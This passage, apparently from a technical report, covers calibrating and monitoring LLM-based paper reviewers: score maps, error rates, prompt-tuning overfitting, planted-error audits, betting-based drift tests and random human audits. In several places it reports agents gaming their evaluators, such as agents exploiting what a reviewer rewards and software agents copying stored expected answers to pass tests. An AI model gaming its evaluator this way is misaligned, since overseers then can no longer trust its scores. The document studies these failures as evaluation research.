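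Claims of better-than-human agreement therefore need closer scrutiny when they are based on the distance between scores. *Style over Substance?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the average of a paper's referees than a held-out referee did, with an alignment of 0.882 against 0.835 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Its better evidence is that a random accepted paper outscored a random rejected one about 71 percent of the time. This figure, called the AUC, depends only on the order of the scores, and a constant score would get 50 percent.

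### The Stanford Agentic Reviewer

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free website for authors who want quick feedback, uses a regression as its map. Jiang and Ng, in *Tech Overview*, explain that the system converts a paper to text, searches for related work, summarises the most relevant papers and then writes a review. The language model doesn't choose the overall score. It gives seven sub-scores, for originality, the importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to other researchers, and how well the paper places itself among earlier work. A linear regression turns these into one number:

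$$\hat{h} = w_0 + w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_7 s_7$$

To find the weights, Jiang and Ng drew 300 ICLR 2025 submissions at random and dropped three that authors had withdrawn before receiving any scores. They fitted the weights on 150 papers and tested the result on the other 147. With only eight numbers to fit, the regression could not easily overfit the 150 papers. Unlike a monotone map of a single score, it can also change the order of papers, which helps if referees care more about soundness than about clarity.

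On the test papers, the fitted score had a rank correlation of 0.42 with one referee, compared with 0.41 between two referees. With 147 papers, the 95 percent interval around 0.42 runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.55, so the automated reviewer could be noticeably better or worse than a referee. The fitted score's AUC for predicting acceptance was 0.75, compared with 0.84 for one referee's score. Jiang and Ng note that the AUC comparison is unfair to their system because the referee's score helped determine the decision.

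This is a sound test of a modest claim, for one conference in one year. The human benchmark also changes, so "as good as a referee" may mean something rather different from one year to the next. Across all ICLR 2026 papers, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.18 between referees before authors had replied.

### The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer

The AI Scientist's reviewer has two published validations. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested the original version, built on GPT-4o, on 500 ICLR 2022 papers. The model rejected nearly every paper when it gave its own verdict. Lu and colleagues then ignored the verdicts and accepted every paper with a score of at least 6. Yamada and colleagues tested the 2026 version on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which the underlying model might have seen in training, and on a separate set from 2025, which it couldn't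 have seen.

| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 2024 version, own verdict | ICLR 2022 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 2024 version, threshold of 6 | ICLR 2022 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 2026 version | ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 2026 version | ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

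The false-positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would have accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it would have rejected. On the 2025 papers, the automated reviewer's false-positive rate equals the human committee's false-negative rate and vice versa, so the two have the same balanced accuracy. Yamada and colleagues also report a higher F1 score for the automated reviewer than for humans (0.67 against 0.49), but F1 doesn't count correct rejections and so favours lenient reviewers.

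A developer who uses the reviewer as a filter will care a lot about which errors it makes. If referees would accept a share $p$ of an agent's papers, the share of good papers among those that pass the filter is

$$\frac{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}{p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

where FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates. Suppose the agent writes 100 papers and referees would accept 10. The automated reviewer passes about 8 of those 10, along with 47 of the 90 bad ones, so only 15 percent of the papers that pass are good. A filter with the human committee's error rates would pass about 5 good papers and 15 bad ones, which is 24 percent.

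The automated reviewer is more useful for rejecting papers than for accepting them. Of the 45 papers it rejects in this example, fewer than 2 are good, but a pass is only weak evidence that a paper is good. Raising the threshold would reduce false positives but also reject more good papers. The two rows for the 2024 version show the reverse, with a lower threshold rejecting fewer good papers but passing more bad ones.

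The drop from 0.69 to 0.66 between older and newer papers is within the margins of error, so memory of published decisions probably didn't help the reviewer much. But all of these rates come from papers written by people, and the false-positive rate could be much higher than 0.52 for papers by an agent that has learned what the reviewer scores highly.

### Tests on ICLR papers in 2026

Weaker models' scores fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale. Alharbi tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two open models well behind the current best, on 165 ICLR 2026 papers. Human reviewers' scores averaged 3.4 for clear rejections, 5.4 for borderline papers and 6.8 for clear acceptances. When given only the text, both models had average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group.

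Fichtl and colleagues had similar trouble with Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, which gave an average score of 7.9 to papers that referees had scored at 4.3. GPT-5 also scored the papers too high, at 6.8, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the referees' averages, while the other two models' correlations were close to zero. A linear map would therefore make GPT-5's scores useful but not the others', even though all three models' scores looked inflated.

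Inflation isn't universal, either. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports an average gap of +1.81 points for Llama-3.3-70B on ICLR 2025 papers and −0.54 for GPT-5.4.

Stronger models can tell accepted papers from rejected ones but have trouble telling the best accepted papers from the rest. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR 2026 papers on matched topics. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third chosen for talks, the conference's highest category. GPT-5.4 and Claude had median scores of 4 for rejected papers and 6 for both accepted groups. Gemini's medians were 6, 8 and 8. The human medians were 4.0, 5.3 and 6.5, and only the human scores differed between talks and posters by more than chance would explain.

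The referees have an advantage here too, because their scores helped the organisers choose the talks. The two NeurIPS committees barely agreed about such choices, so it is unclear how much real quality the models failed to detect.

*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, November 2026) had twenty current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review ICLR 2027 submissions before the conference had decided on them, so the models couldn't already know the decisions. ICLR now uses a four-point scale, on which 3 and 4 favour acceptance. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while referees did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rated 23 of 24 papers a 2, just below the scores that favour acceptance, so a developer can't assume that automated scores are always too high.

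Guo also asked each model for the paper's percentile rank among all submissions, and this worked much better. On a small set of ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance, but its percentiles reached 0.66. On undecided ICLR 2027 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average of two referees, compared with 0.23 for a third referee on the same 99 papers. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to +0.42. Current models therefore rank ordinary submissions about as well as one referee, and quite possibly better.

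The models still struggle with the best papers. Guo included papers that had won awards at major conferences and left out any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 16 of the remaining 20 a score of 1 or 2, and its median percentile for award winners was 56.5, the same as for the ordinary sample. Gemini 4 Argon did better, with a median of 77 for award winners and 58 for the ordinary sample.

Changing the prompt is an easy way to move scores closer to the referees'. Qin and colleagues tried ten prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from 2025, on 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers. Four of them show the pattern:

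| Prompt | Average gap | Average absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and review form only | 1.46 | 1.58 | 0.377 |
| Standard review instructions | 1.33 | 1.46 | 0.423 |
| Adds an area chair's advice to be selective | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.387 |
| Adds past scores and an order to mark down | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.321 |

The last prompt told the model to form a score and then usually lower it by about a point. It almost eliminated the average gap but produced the worst ordering of the ten, so someone who looked only at the averages would have chosen it. Showing the model judged papers as examples doesn't reliably help either. When Huang and Zhou gave GPT-4o-mini three similar papers with their scores, its average gap grew from 2.13 to 2.51 points, probably because the examples covered too narrow a range of scores.

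### When the fit does not carry over

A map that works on held-out papers from the calibration set can still fail on an agent's papers. One reason is that the model may remember the papers in the set. In Guo's test, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers from their titles alone, and named the correct first author all 27 times it gave a name. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra recognised none.

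Recognising a paper doesn't necessarily make a model's review more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6 stated in 11 reviews that it recognised the paper, and it accepted all 11, where its usual behaviour would lead us to expect about 5. The conference had rejected three of those papers, and a fourth had been withdrawn by its authors. A model can't recognise an agent's new papers, so its scores on papers it remembers are a bad guide to how it will score new ones.

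No choice of publication year for the calibration papers avoids both problems. Reviews of older papers may be in every current model's training data. Using papers that appeared after that data ends avoids this, but their referees are the most likely to have used a language model.

Scores can also shift with the field. After Qin and colleagues applied their linear map to four models, all four still scored papers on learning theory 0.36 to 0.62 points lower than the referees did, and scored papers on the social and ethical side of AI higher than the referees did. An agent that moves from theory to ethics will therefore widen the average gap even if its research is no better or worse. A developer can fit a separate map for each field, but each map will then be fitted to fewer papers.

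A map fitted on one year's papers may also fail on another year's. Claude Opus 4.6 put 82 percent of Guo's main ICLR 2027 sample on the accept side, but only 28 percent of the ICLR 2026 papers that it didn't claim to recognise. The two samples had different mixes of papers, which probably explains part of the gap. Guo also cites a study in which thresholds fitted on ICLR 2025 worked on ICLR 2024, so maps sometimes carry over. The change to a four-point scale makes any map fitted to the old scores obsolete, and a new version of the model can do the same.

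The move from human-written to agent-written papers is the most serious problem. A calibration set of human-written papers estimates

$$\mathbb{E}[h \mid a,\ \text{written by people}]$$

the average referee score $h$ among such papers with automated score $a$. The developer needs the same average for papers written by the agent. The two are equal only if, among papers with the same automated score, knowing who wrote them tells us nothing about what referees would think.

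Optimisation breaks this condition by rewarding whatever raises $a$, whether or not it raises $h$. Qin and colleagues found that papers with titles in the longest third had gaps 0.74 to 0.91 points larger than those in the shortest third, after adjusting for other features. If long titles cause higher scores, an agent could gain most of a point by lengthening its titles, and the fitted map would count the gain as quality.

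CycleReviewer seems to have failed in this way. Adding more human-written papers to the calibration set only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average. Correcting the error requires referee scores for agent-written papers, and few exist outside events such as Agents4Science, a conference for papers by AI systems.

### Tuning on the same set too often

Developers rarely stop at one prompt. Suppose someone tries $k$ prompts on the same $n$ papers and keeps the one that most often matches the referees' decisions. Even if all the prompts are equally good, some will do better than others by luck, and the developer will pick a lucky one. For a measure that is an average of values between 0 and 1, the expected excess of the best prompt is at most

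$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}$$

With 50 prompts and 150 papers, the bound is 0.11, so a prompt that really agrees with referees on 66 percent of papers could appear to agree on 77 percent. The bound is a little pessimistic. In this example, the expected excess would be about 0.09 if the 50 prompts made unrelated errors, and smaller if they were variations on each other. Most developers would still see a gain of 0.09 as real progress. With 1,500 papers, the bound falls below 0.04.

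Wahi's judge of software quality shows how large the effect can be on a small set. The judge's ratings exactly matched the reference ratings 80 percent of the time on the 15 code directories that Wahi used for tuning, but only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54. Since the 54 include those 15, agreement on the other 39 was probably only about 41 percent. By the formula, ten attempts on 15 items could produce an excess of 0.28 through luck alone, which is as large as the whole drop from 80 to 51.9 percent.

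Overfitting may not be the only cause. Senior engineers rated the 15 directories, but a language model tuned to imitate them rated the other 39, so the judge's scores were also compared with a different rater's. The 51.9 percent came from the best of six versions that Wahi tried on the full set, and the original scored 46.3 percent. The bound for six versions and 54 items is 0.13, which is larger than the gain of 0.056, so that gain could be luck as well.

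The usual protection is to split the papers into three parts, fit the map on one, choose between prompts on another, and use the last only once, at the end. ICLR has enough papers for this. Guo goes further by fixing and timestamping the analysis before the ICLR 2027 decisions, due on 16 December 2026, so that nobody can tune it to fit them. A developer with only 30 refereed papers by an agent has too few to split this way and should try very few prompts on them.

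### Papers with planted errors

Developers can also make test papers without referees, by inserting an error into a paper and checking whether the automated reviewer detects it. The altered copy is worse than the original regardless of what a referee would say. Running the reviewer on unaltered papers shows how often it reports errors that aren't there.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors included mathematical slips, wrong numbers, misreported citations and general inconsistencies, each in subtle, clear and blatant forms. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found 64 percent of the errors in the machine learning papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 44 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11 percent. Much longer instructions raised these figures to 81, 72 and 51 percent.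 For most systems, a panel of language models judged fewer than 10 percent of the complaints about the unaltered papers to be false.

These results also matter for calibration, because learning to write like a referee evidently doesn't teach a model to check a paper. OpenReviewer-8B, trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found under 2 percent of the errors in either field, though this is partly because the model is small. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, tested only on astrophysics, found 40.7 percent. It reads only the first 15 pages of a paper, and astrophysics papers are very different from the ICLR papers used to set its weights.

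Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, inserted 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 papers and graded each by how directly it affected the paper's main claims. Their own system, which reads a paper three times before writing its review, found over 70 percent of the contradictions in main claims. When they tested it on real papers that authors had withdrawn because of a mistake, it found a problem similar to the acknowledged one in 26 percent of them, and an exact match in 16 percent. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, which may have made the task harder for a system designed for machine learning. The three rival systems in the study also did worse on the real errors.

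A short instruction can help even weak models find more errors. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large found 12.1 percent of the 145 errors that Alharbi planted, and 22.2 percent when told to cross-check the paper's claims. Alharbi also found that half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the models had never received.

A model can find an error without marking the paper down for it. Guo describes an award-winning paper in which four models all noticed the same discrepancy between the abstract and a later section, but rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2. A developer who optimises for a score should therefore compare the scores of the altered and unaltered copies as well as count the errors the review mentions.

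This comparison needs no referees and works on an agent's own papers, where most calibration sets fail. It can't test whether the reviewer recognises a dull idea or an unimportant result. It also misses invented data, because the made-up results in CycleResearcher's papers could agree with the text around them.

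## Re-scoring a fixed set to detect changes in the reviewer

A developer can check whether the automated reviewer has changed by having it re-score a fixed calibration set at intervals. The papers and the referees' scores stay the same, so a lasting shift in the average gap between the reviewer's scores and the referees' must come from the reviewer.

Such shifts can be large. Guo had two versions of Claude Opus, released about seven months apart, review the same 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions. Opus 4.6 put 62 percent of them on the accept side, and Opus 5.5 only 10 percent. Ninety-five papers moved from accept to reject, and none moved the other way. A developer who switched reviewer versions halfway through a project might conclude that the agent had become much worse.

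Staying with one model version helps only for a while, because providers retire old models. Sunkavalli (2026) lost access to one of 12 models midway through the study of automated essay marking in *LLM Judges as Raters*. A provider can also change a model's output without releasing a new version. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

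### The procedure

Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, sets out a way to watch for such changes continuously. Li had in mind companies that use one language model to score the output of another, such as a chatbot's answers. Applied to papers, the procedure is:

1. Before monitoring starts, set aside some papers with referee scores and use them for nothing else.
2. Have the automated reviewer score all of them, and record the average gap as the baseline.
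3. As the reviewer works through the agent's new papers, draw a fixed paper at random at a set rate, such as once for every five new papers. Score it again with the same prompt and settings.
4. Compare the gap on that paper with the baseline, and update a running total of the evidence that the average has moved.
5. Raise an alarm when the evidence reaches a threshold.

Step 4 is the difficult step because the developer looks at the evidence after every re-score. An ordinary significance test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate only if the developer runs it once, since each further look adds another chance of a false alarm.

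### Testing by betting

Li's solution is an anytime-valid test, which the developer may check after every observation without raising the false-alarm rate above the stated limit. It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and, before each re-score, bets that the gap will be above the baseline. If the reviewer hasn't changed, these bets are fair, so the stake goes up and down but its expected value stays at 1. If the reviewer has become more lenient, the gambler wins on average and the stake tends to grow. A very large stake is therefore strong evidence of a change.

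To turn this into a formula, rescale the automated score $a_i$ and the mean referee score $h_i$ so that both run from 0 to 1. The rescaled gap for re-score $i$ is

$$g_i = \frac{a_i - h_i + 1}{2}$$

which also lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores agree. If $g_0$ is the average of this quantity when monitoring begins, the stake changes by

$$W_i = W_{i-1}\left[1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - g_0)\right], \qquad W_0 = 1$$

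Here $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose using only earlier results. It can't exceed $1/g_0$, which keeps the stake from falling below zero. The gambler uses a second stake, with the sign of $g_i - g_0$ reversed, to bet that the reviewer has become stricter.

In an invented example on ICLR's old scale of 1 to 10, the baseline gap is zero, so $g_0$ is 0.5, and the bet stays at 2.

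1. The automated score is 1.8 points above the referees'. That is a fifth of the 9-point range, so $g_1 = 0.6$ and the stake becomes 1 × 1.2 = 1.2.
2. On the next fixed paper it is 0.9 points below, so $g_2 = 0.45$ and the stake falls to 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08.
3. On the third it is 1.8 points above again, and the stake rises to 1.08 × 1.2 = 1.296.

The alarm threshold comes from a result called Ville's inequality. If the reviewer hasn't changed, then for any limit $\alpha$

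$$P\left(W_i \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ for some } i\right) \le \alpha$$

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates the idea with a series of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. Likewise, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake is at most 1 in 20, because a gambler who could reach it more often, and stopped there, would come out ahead on average, which fair bets don't allow.

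With two stakes, one for each direction, the threshold for a 10 percent limit is 2/0.1 = 20. The stake in the example has reached only 1.296, so it is still far from an alarm. If the reviewer gives $R$ separate sub-scores, the developer needs $2R$ stakes and a threshold of $2R/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the limit. Li used five sub-scores and a 10 percent limit for the chatbot answers, so the threshold was 100.

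The true false-alarm rate is usually below the limit. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a developer who commits in advance to a maximum number of re-scores can use a lower threshold.

Li sets each bet to the average of the past deviations divided by the average of their squares, which makes the stake grow at close to the fastest possible rate. Suppose that after a change the deviations $g_i - g_0$ have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Expanding the logarithm of the stake to second order, the number of re-scores needed to reach a threshold $T$ is about

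$$n \approx 2\ln T\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

Small changes are therefore slow to detect. If gaps on single papers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the threshold is 20, detecting a quarter-point shift takes about 220 re-scores, and detecting a shift half that size takes about 870. Real tests take longer because the gambler must first learn how much to bet.

### Results on chatbot answers and summaries

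Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers and 1,498 summaries of Reddit posts, all with human ratings, but not on research papers. Each run was a stream of 1,200 items, and the reviewer changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash at item 300. The new model raised most sub-scores by 2 to 7 percent of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 10, 7 percent would be about 0.6 points.

| Fixed items | Re-scoring rate | Re-scores after the change | Change detected, chatbot answers | Change detected, summaries |
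|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 20 | 45 | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 runs |
| 150 | 1 in 8 | 113 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 1 in 5 | 180 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

The 60 runs are random streams built around one model change, so they give little evidence of how well the method would detect other changes. The perfect detection rate is also slightly generous. Another of Li's tables lists it as 97 percent, apparently because two of the 60 alarms were false alarms raised before the change.

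The number of fixed items and the re-scoring rate vary together in the table, but the rate probably matters more. With 200 fixed items and a rate of one in five, the typical alarm on chatbot answers came 498 items after the reviewer changed, or about 100 re-scores. At one in twenty, the stream ended after 45 re-scores, so most runs would have missed the change however many different items the fixed set contained.

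False alarms stayed within the limit, at 2 of 60 unchanged streams. Li compared this result with that of a z-test on the most recent gaps, repeated after every re-score, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. The z-test gave false alarms on 75 percent of the unchanged chatbot streams and 67 percent of the summary streams. Page–Hinkley, a more conservative classical method, kept false alarms on chatbot answers to 8 percent but detected the model change in only 8 percent of runs.

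Automated reviewers are noisier in practice than in these experiments. Li replayed stored scores, so an unchanged reviewer always gave the same item the same score. *Review Arcade* (2026) ran four open models three times on the same papers with the same prompt, and for 40.5 percent of papers at least one run gave a different score. The averages over many papers barely moved, so this noise should matter less for a set of 200. With a small set, a baseline from a single run may be slightly wrong, and after enough re-scores the test will flag that error as a change in the reviewer. Scoring each fixed paper several times at the start reduces the error in the baseline.

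### Detecting a change without referees

Detecting a change doesn't require referee scores. The same referee score is subtracted from a paper's old and new automated scores, so the average change in the gap equals the average change in the automated score. Comparing each paper's new score with its old one also removes the differences between papers, which otherwise make $\sigma$ larger.

Sunkavalli scored the same student essays with the old and new versions of a model. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of five version changes at least 86 percent of the time, but detecting the smallest change took about 100. These were single before-and-after comparisons. A developer who wants to check continuously would still need an anytime-valid test, but could run it on the paired differences in scores.

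Some methods can detect changes in a model without using papers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to its output, and can detect a single step of further training. Not every provider reveals these probabilities, and a detectable change in the model may have no effect on its scores. Such a method is useful for deciding when to re-score the fixed set.

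The referee scores show whether the reviewer has moved towards or away from the referees, and they let the developer correct for the change. One of Sunkavalli's version changes would have made a group of students appear to decline by 133 points out of 1,000. Fitting a new correction to 100 human-marked essays removed the false decline almost entirely.

### Deciding whether the reviewer or the papers changed

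If the automated scores of an agent's new papers fall, the papers may have become worse or the reviewer may have become stricter. Li tries to separate these by running a second betting test on the new items, which raises an alarm when their scores fall. The verdict depends on the order of the alarms and on a waiting period of $W$ items, called the guard window:

- If neither test raises an alarm, the verdict is that nothing changed.
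- If the fixed-set alarm comes first, or within $W$ items after the new-item alarm, the verdict is that the reviewer changed.
- If the new-item alarm comes and no fixed-set alarm follows within $W$ items, the verdict is that the items changed.

The waiting period is necessary because a stricter reviewer lowers the scores of both new items and the fixed set, and the new-item test may reach its threshold first. The rule gives the wrong label if the fixed-set alarm arrives more than $W$ items later.

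Too few re-scores make this likely. Li artificially lowered the reviewer's scores by a quarter of the scale and set $W$ to 50. With 200 fixed items re-scored at a rate of one in five, the rule correctly attributed the drop to the reviewer in all 60 chatbot runs. With 50 items at a rate of one in twenty, it wrongly attributed the drop to the chatbot in 48 of the 60. The test on new items was no worse, but the typical fixed-set alarm came after 420 items instead of 120.

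Waiting longer reduces labelling errors. When Li changed the prompt to make the reviewer stricter, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the chatbot in 29 of 120 runs with a window of 50 items, and in 10 with a window of 300. In half of these runs the chatbot had also got worse, but the rule is designed to label the reviewer as the cause when both change. The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash never led to the wrong label, but that was an easier case because the new model mostly raised scores and the new-item test only responds to falls.

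Waiting is less attractive for research agents, which produce papers far more slowly than a chatbot produces answers. At ten papers a week, a window of 300 papers lasts more than half a year. It is better to re-score the whole fixed set as soon as the new papers' scores trigger an alarm. If the reviewer has changed, the developer should correct for that and then look at the new papers again, since they may have changed too.

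### Why the fixed set cannot detect paper drift

Write $F$ for the fixed papers. The average gap on them at time $t$ is

$$G_t^F = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x \in F}\left[a_t(x) - h(x)\right]$$

This formula doesn't use the agent's new papers, so if the reviewer is unchanged, $G_t^F$ stays the same no matter what the agent writes.

Suppose an agent learns that the reviewer gives higher scores to confident prose. Its average automated score rises from 5 to 7, while referees would still give its papers a 5. The gap has grown by 2 points, but the fixed set shows no change. Li's new-item test also reports no change, because it checks only for drops in scores. A test that also checked for rises would detect the increase but couldn't determine whether the papers had improved.

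Re-scoring a fixed set can miss an agent that has learned to exploit an unchanged reviewer, and CycleResearcher is a likely example. Its developers trained the automated reviewer before the agent, so re-scoring old ICLR papers would have given the same results before and after the agent's training, with no warning of the low scores that human experts gave the agent's papers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites a similar case in mathematics, in which training against a language model's judgments raised the share of answers it approved while their accuracy stayed flat.

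A small gap on the fixed set doesn't show that a reviewer will be hard to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared language models as judges of creative writing. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a static test, but often did worse than the others when used to train a writing model.

The frozen scores also can't show whether the referees' standard has changed. Of the three causes of a growing gap, re-scoring the fixed set can detect only reviewer drift.

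### Changes that the average misses

Reviewer drift may differ in size between the fixed papers and the agent's papers. Guo compared two versions of Opus and found that their acceptance rates differed by 68 percentage points on one sample of ICLR 2027 submissions and by 44 on another, but by only 14 on 21 ICLR 2026 papers that neither version claimed to recognise. Both versions rated the ICLR 2026 papers lower, which left fewer for the stricter version to move below the acceptance threshold.

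The direction of the change can also depend on the quality of the papers. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, used successive versions of three open models to score research proposals based on machine learning submissions. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially constructed set, but by only 0.11 on a broader one. On the broader set, it was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. A correction estimated from a fixed set of mostly weak papers would therefore be wrong for an agent that writes good ones.

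The average can also hide a reviewer's failure to distinguish between proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the broader set the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. Its average was higher than the previous version's, so a developer who looked only at the average would probably have subtracted the difference and kept using the model.

Zhang and Yang propose that developers run an audit of about 200 model calls before adopting a new version of the model. The developer first checks whether the scores still separate good proposals from flawed ones, and rejects the new version if they don't. If the ranking of the proposals has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same version, the developer keeps the old version or scores everything again with the new one. Recalibration is enough only if the ranking is intact and the average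 score has moved.

### Refreshing the set and keeping it secret

Referee scores go out of date. ICLR's change to a four-point scale is an obvious case, but referees could also become stricter without any change to the form. A developer can test for this by asking current referees to re-score a fixed set of papers without seeing the old scores.

School testing offers a precedent for re-scoring a fixed set. *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*, from the US government's education statistics agency (NCES), reports how often markers in 2020 agreed with the original marks on nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012. Agreement across the years should be close to the agreement between markers in the original year. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) warns that such comparisons can mislead, depending on how the sample was chosen.

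The developer also needs to refresh the set when the agent moves to new topics or formats. The same reviewer version should score the old and new sets, so that a difference between the papers isn't mistaken for a change in the reviewer. If the stake restarts at 1 after each refresh, the limit on false alarms applies separately to each restart, and ten restarts with a 10 percent limit could produce at least one false alarm up to 65 percent of the time. If there has been no alarm, the developer can carry the old stake over instead, because bets against the new baseline are still fair.

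A new version of the reviewer may also have memorised the fixed papers and their scores. That alone could cause an alarm, or it could hide a real change. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer Qwen model recognised 29 percent of the proposals and the older one 12 percent. Asking the reviewer whether it recognises a paper isn't a reliable check. Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise 19 ICLR 2027 submissions, all of which first appeared online months after its release.

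Tuning the reviewer's prompt on the fixed set causes a similar problem. Letting the agent see the set does less harm, because the agent can't alter the scores that a separate reviewer gives to old papers. The risk is greater when the agent and the reviewer are the same model, since training the agent on the fixed papers also trains the reviewer. Developers should still keep the files out of the agent's reach. Wahi describes software agents that found stored results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They scored 100 percent on tests where agents without access to those results scored between 35 and 89 percent.

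The agent's own unpublished papers, scored by referees, would make the best fixed set. They are less likely than old conference submissions to be in the reviewer's training data, and more similar to the papers the developer wants to score.

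## Random human audits of new papers

Random audits can detect the paper drift that calibration sets miss, because referees read a random sample of the agent's new papers.

### The draw

The order of the steps matters:

1. The agent submits a finished paper. The automated reviewer scores it, and the developer stores both the paper and the score.
2. A random draw decides whether the paper goes to referees. Every paper has the same known chance, such as 5 percent.
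3. Referees score the paper without seeing the automated score, which might pull their own scores towards it.
4. The developer records the gap.

Papers are drawn for audit after submission so that the agent can't tell which ones referees will read. Otherwise it could write those papers for referees and the rest for the automated reviewer. This could happen without the agent planning it. For example, if audits always fell on theory papers, training could improve those papers while the others drifted toward whatever the automated reviewer rewards.

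Every paper in the draw also needs a referee score. If referees decline the papers that are hardest to follow and the developer replaces them with others, the audited papers will be clearer than the agent's usual work, and their average gap may be quite different from the true one.

An audit measures the total change in the gap but doesn't identify its cause. To isolate reviewer drift, the developer can also score the new papers with the old version of the reviewer and compare the two automated scores. The rest of the change comes from paper drift and any change in the referees' standard.

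### The corrected mean

Developers often compare an automated reviewer with people once and, if the two agree well enough, rely on the automated scores from then on. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises this practice. Kim argues that the average human score should remain the quantity to estimate, with automated scores as a cheap supplement. The simplest way to combine the two is

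$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in A}(a_j - h_j)$$

where $N$ is the number of new papers, $A$ is the set of $n$ audited papers, and $a$ and $h$ are the automated and referee scores. In words, it is the average automated score minus the average audited gap. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports an average automated rating of 6.86 and an average human rating of 5.70 across 1,441 conference papers. Suppose a developer had human ratings for only 60 of these papers, chosen at random, and the automated ratings for those 60 averaged 1.25 points higher. Subtracting this gap from the overall automated average would give 6.86 − 1.25 = 5.61, close to the true human average of 5.70. If the gaps on single papers had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the estimate would be within about 0.4 points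 of the true average 95 percent of the time.

The corrected mean is unbiased no matter how the automated reviewer produces its scores, even if they are random numbers. Referees audit a random sample of papers, so the expected gap between automated and referee scores in that sample equals the average gap across all papers. Subtracting the sample's gap from the average automated score therefore gives, in expectation, the average referee score. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that the corrected mean is unbiased for yes-or-no judgments at every sample size, and the same reasoning applies to scores.

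A poor reviewer does make the estimate less precise. Write $\sigma_h$ for the standard deviation of the referees' scores and $\sigma_g$ for that of the gaps. The variance of the corrected mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{N} + \left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right)\sigma_g^2$$

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if referees scored every paper, and the second is the uncertainty added by auditing only some of them. When referees audit a small share of the papers, the total is roughly $\sigma_g^2/n$.

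The formula includes the spread of the gaps but not their average size, so a large constant error doesn't increase the number of audits needed. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports that open-weight models differed from human scores by 2.73 to 3.50 points on average, on a 10-point scale, and that almost all the models were too generous. If one of them overrated every paper by exactly 3 points, one audit would be enough to correct it.

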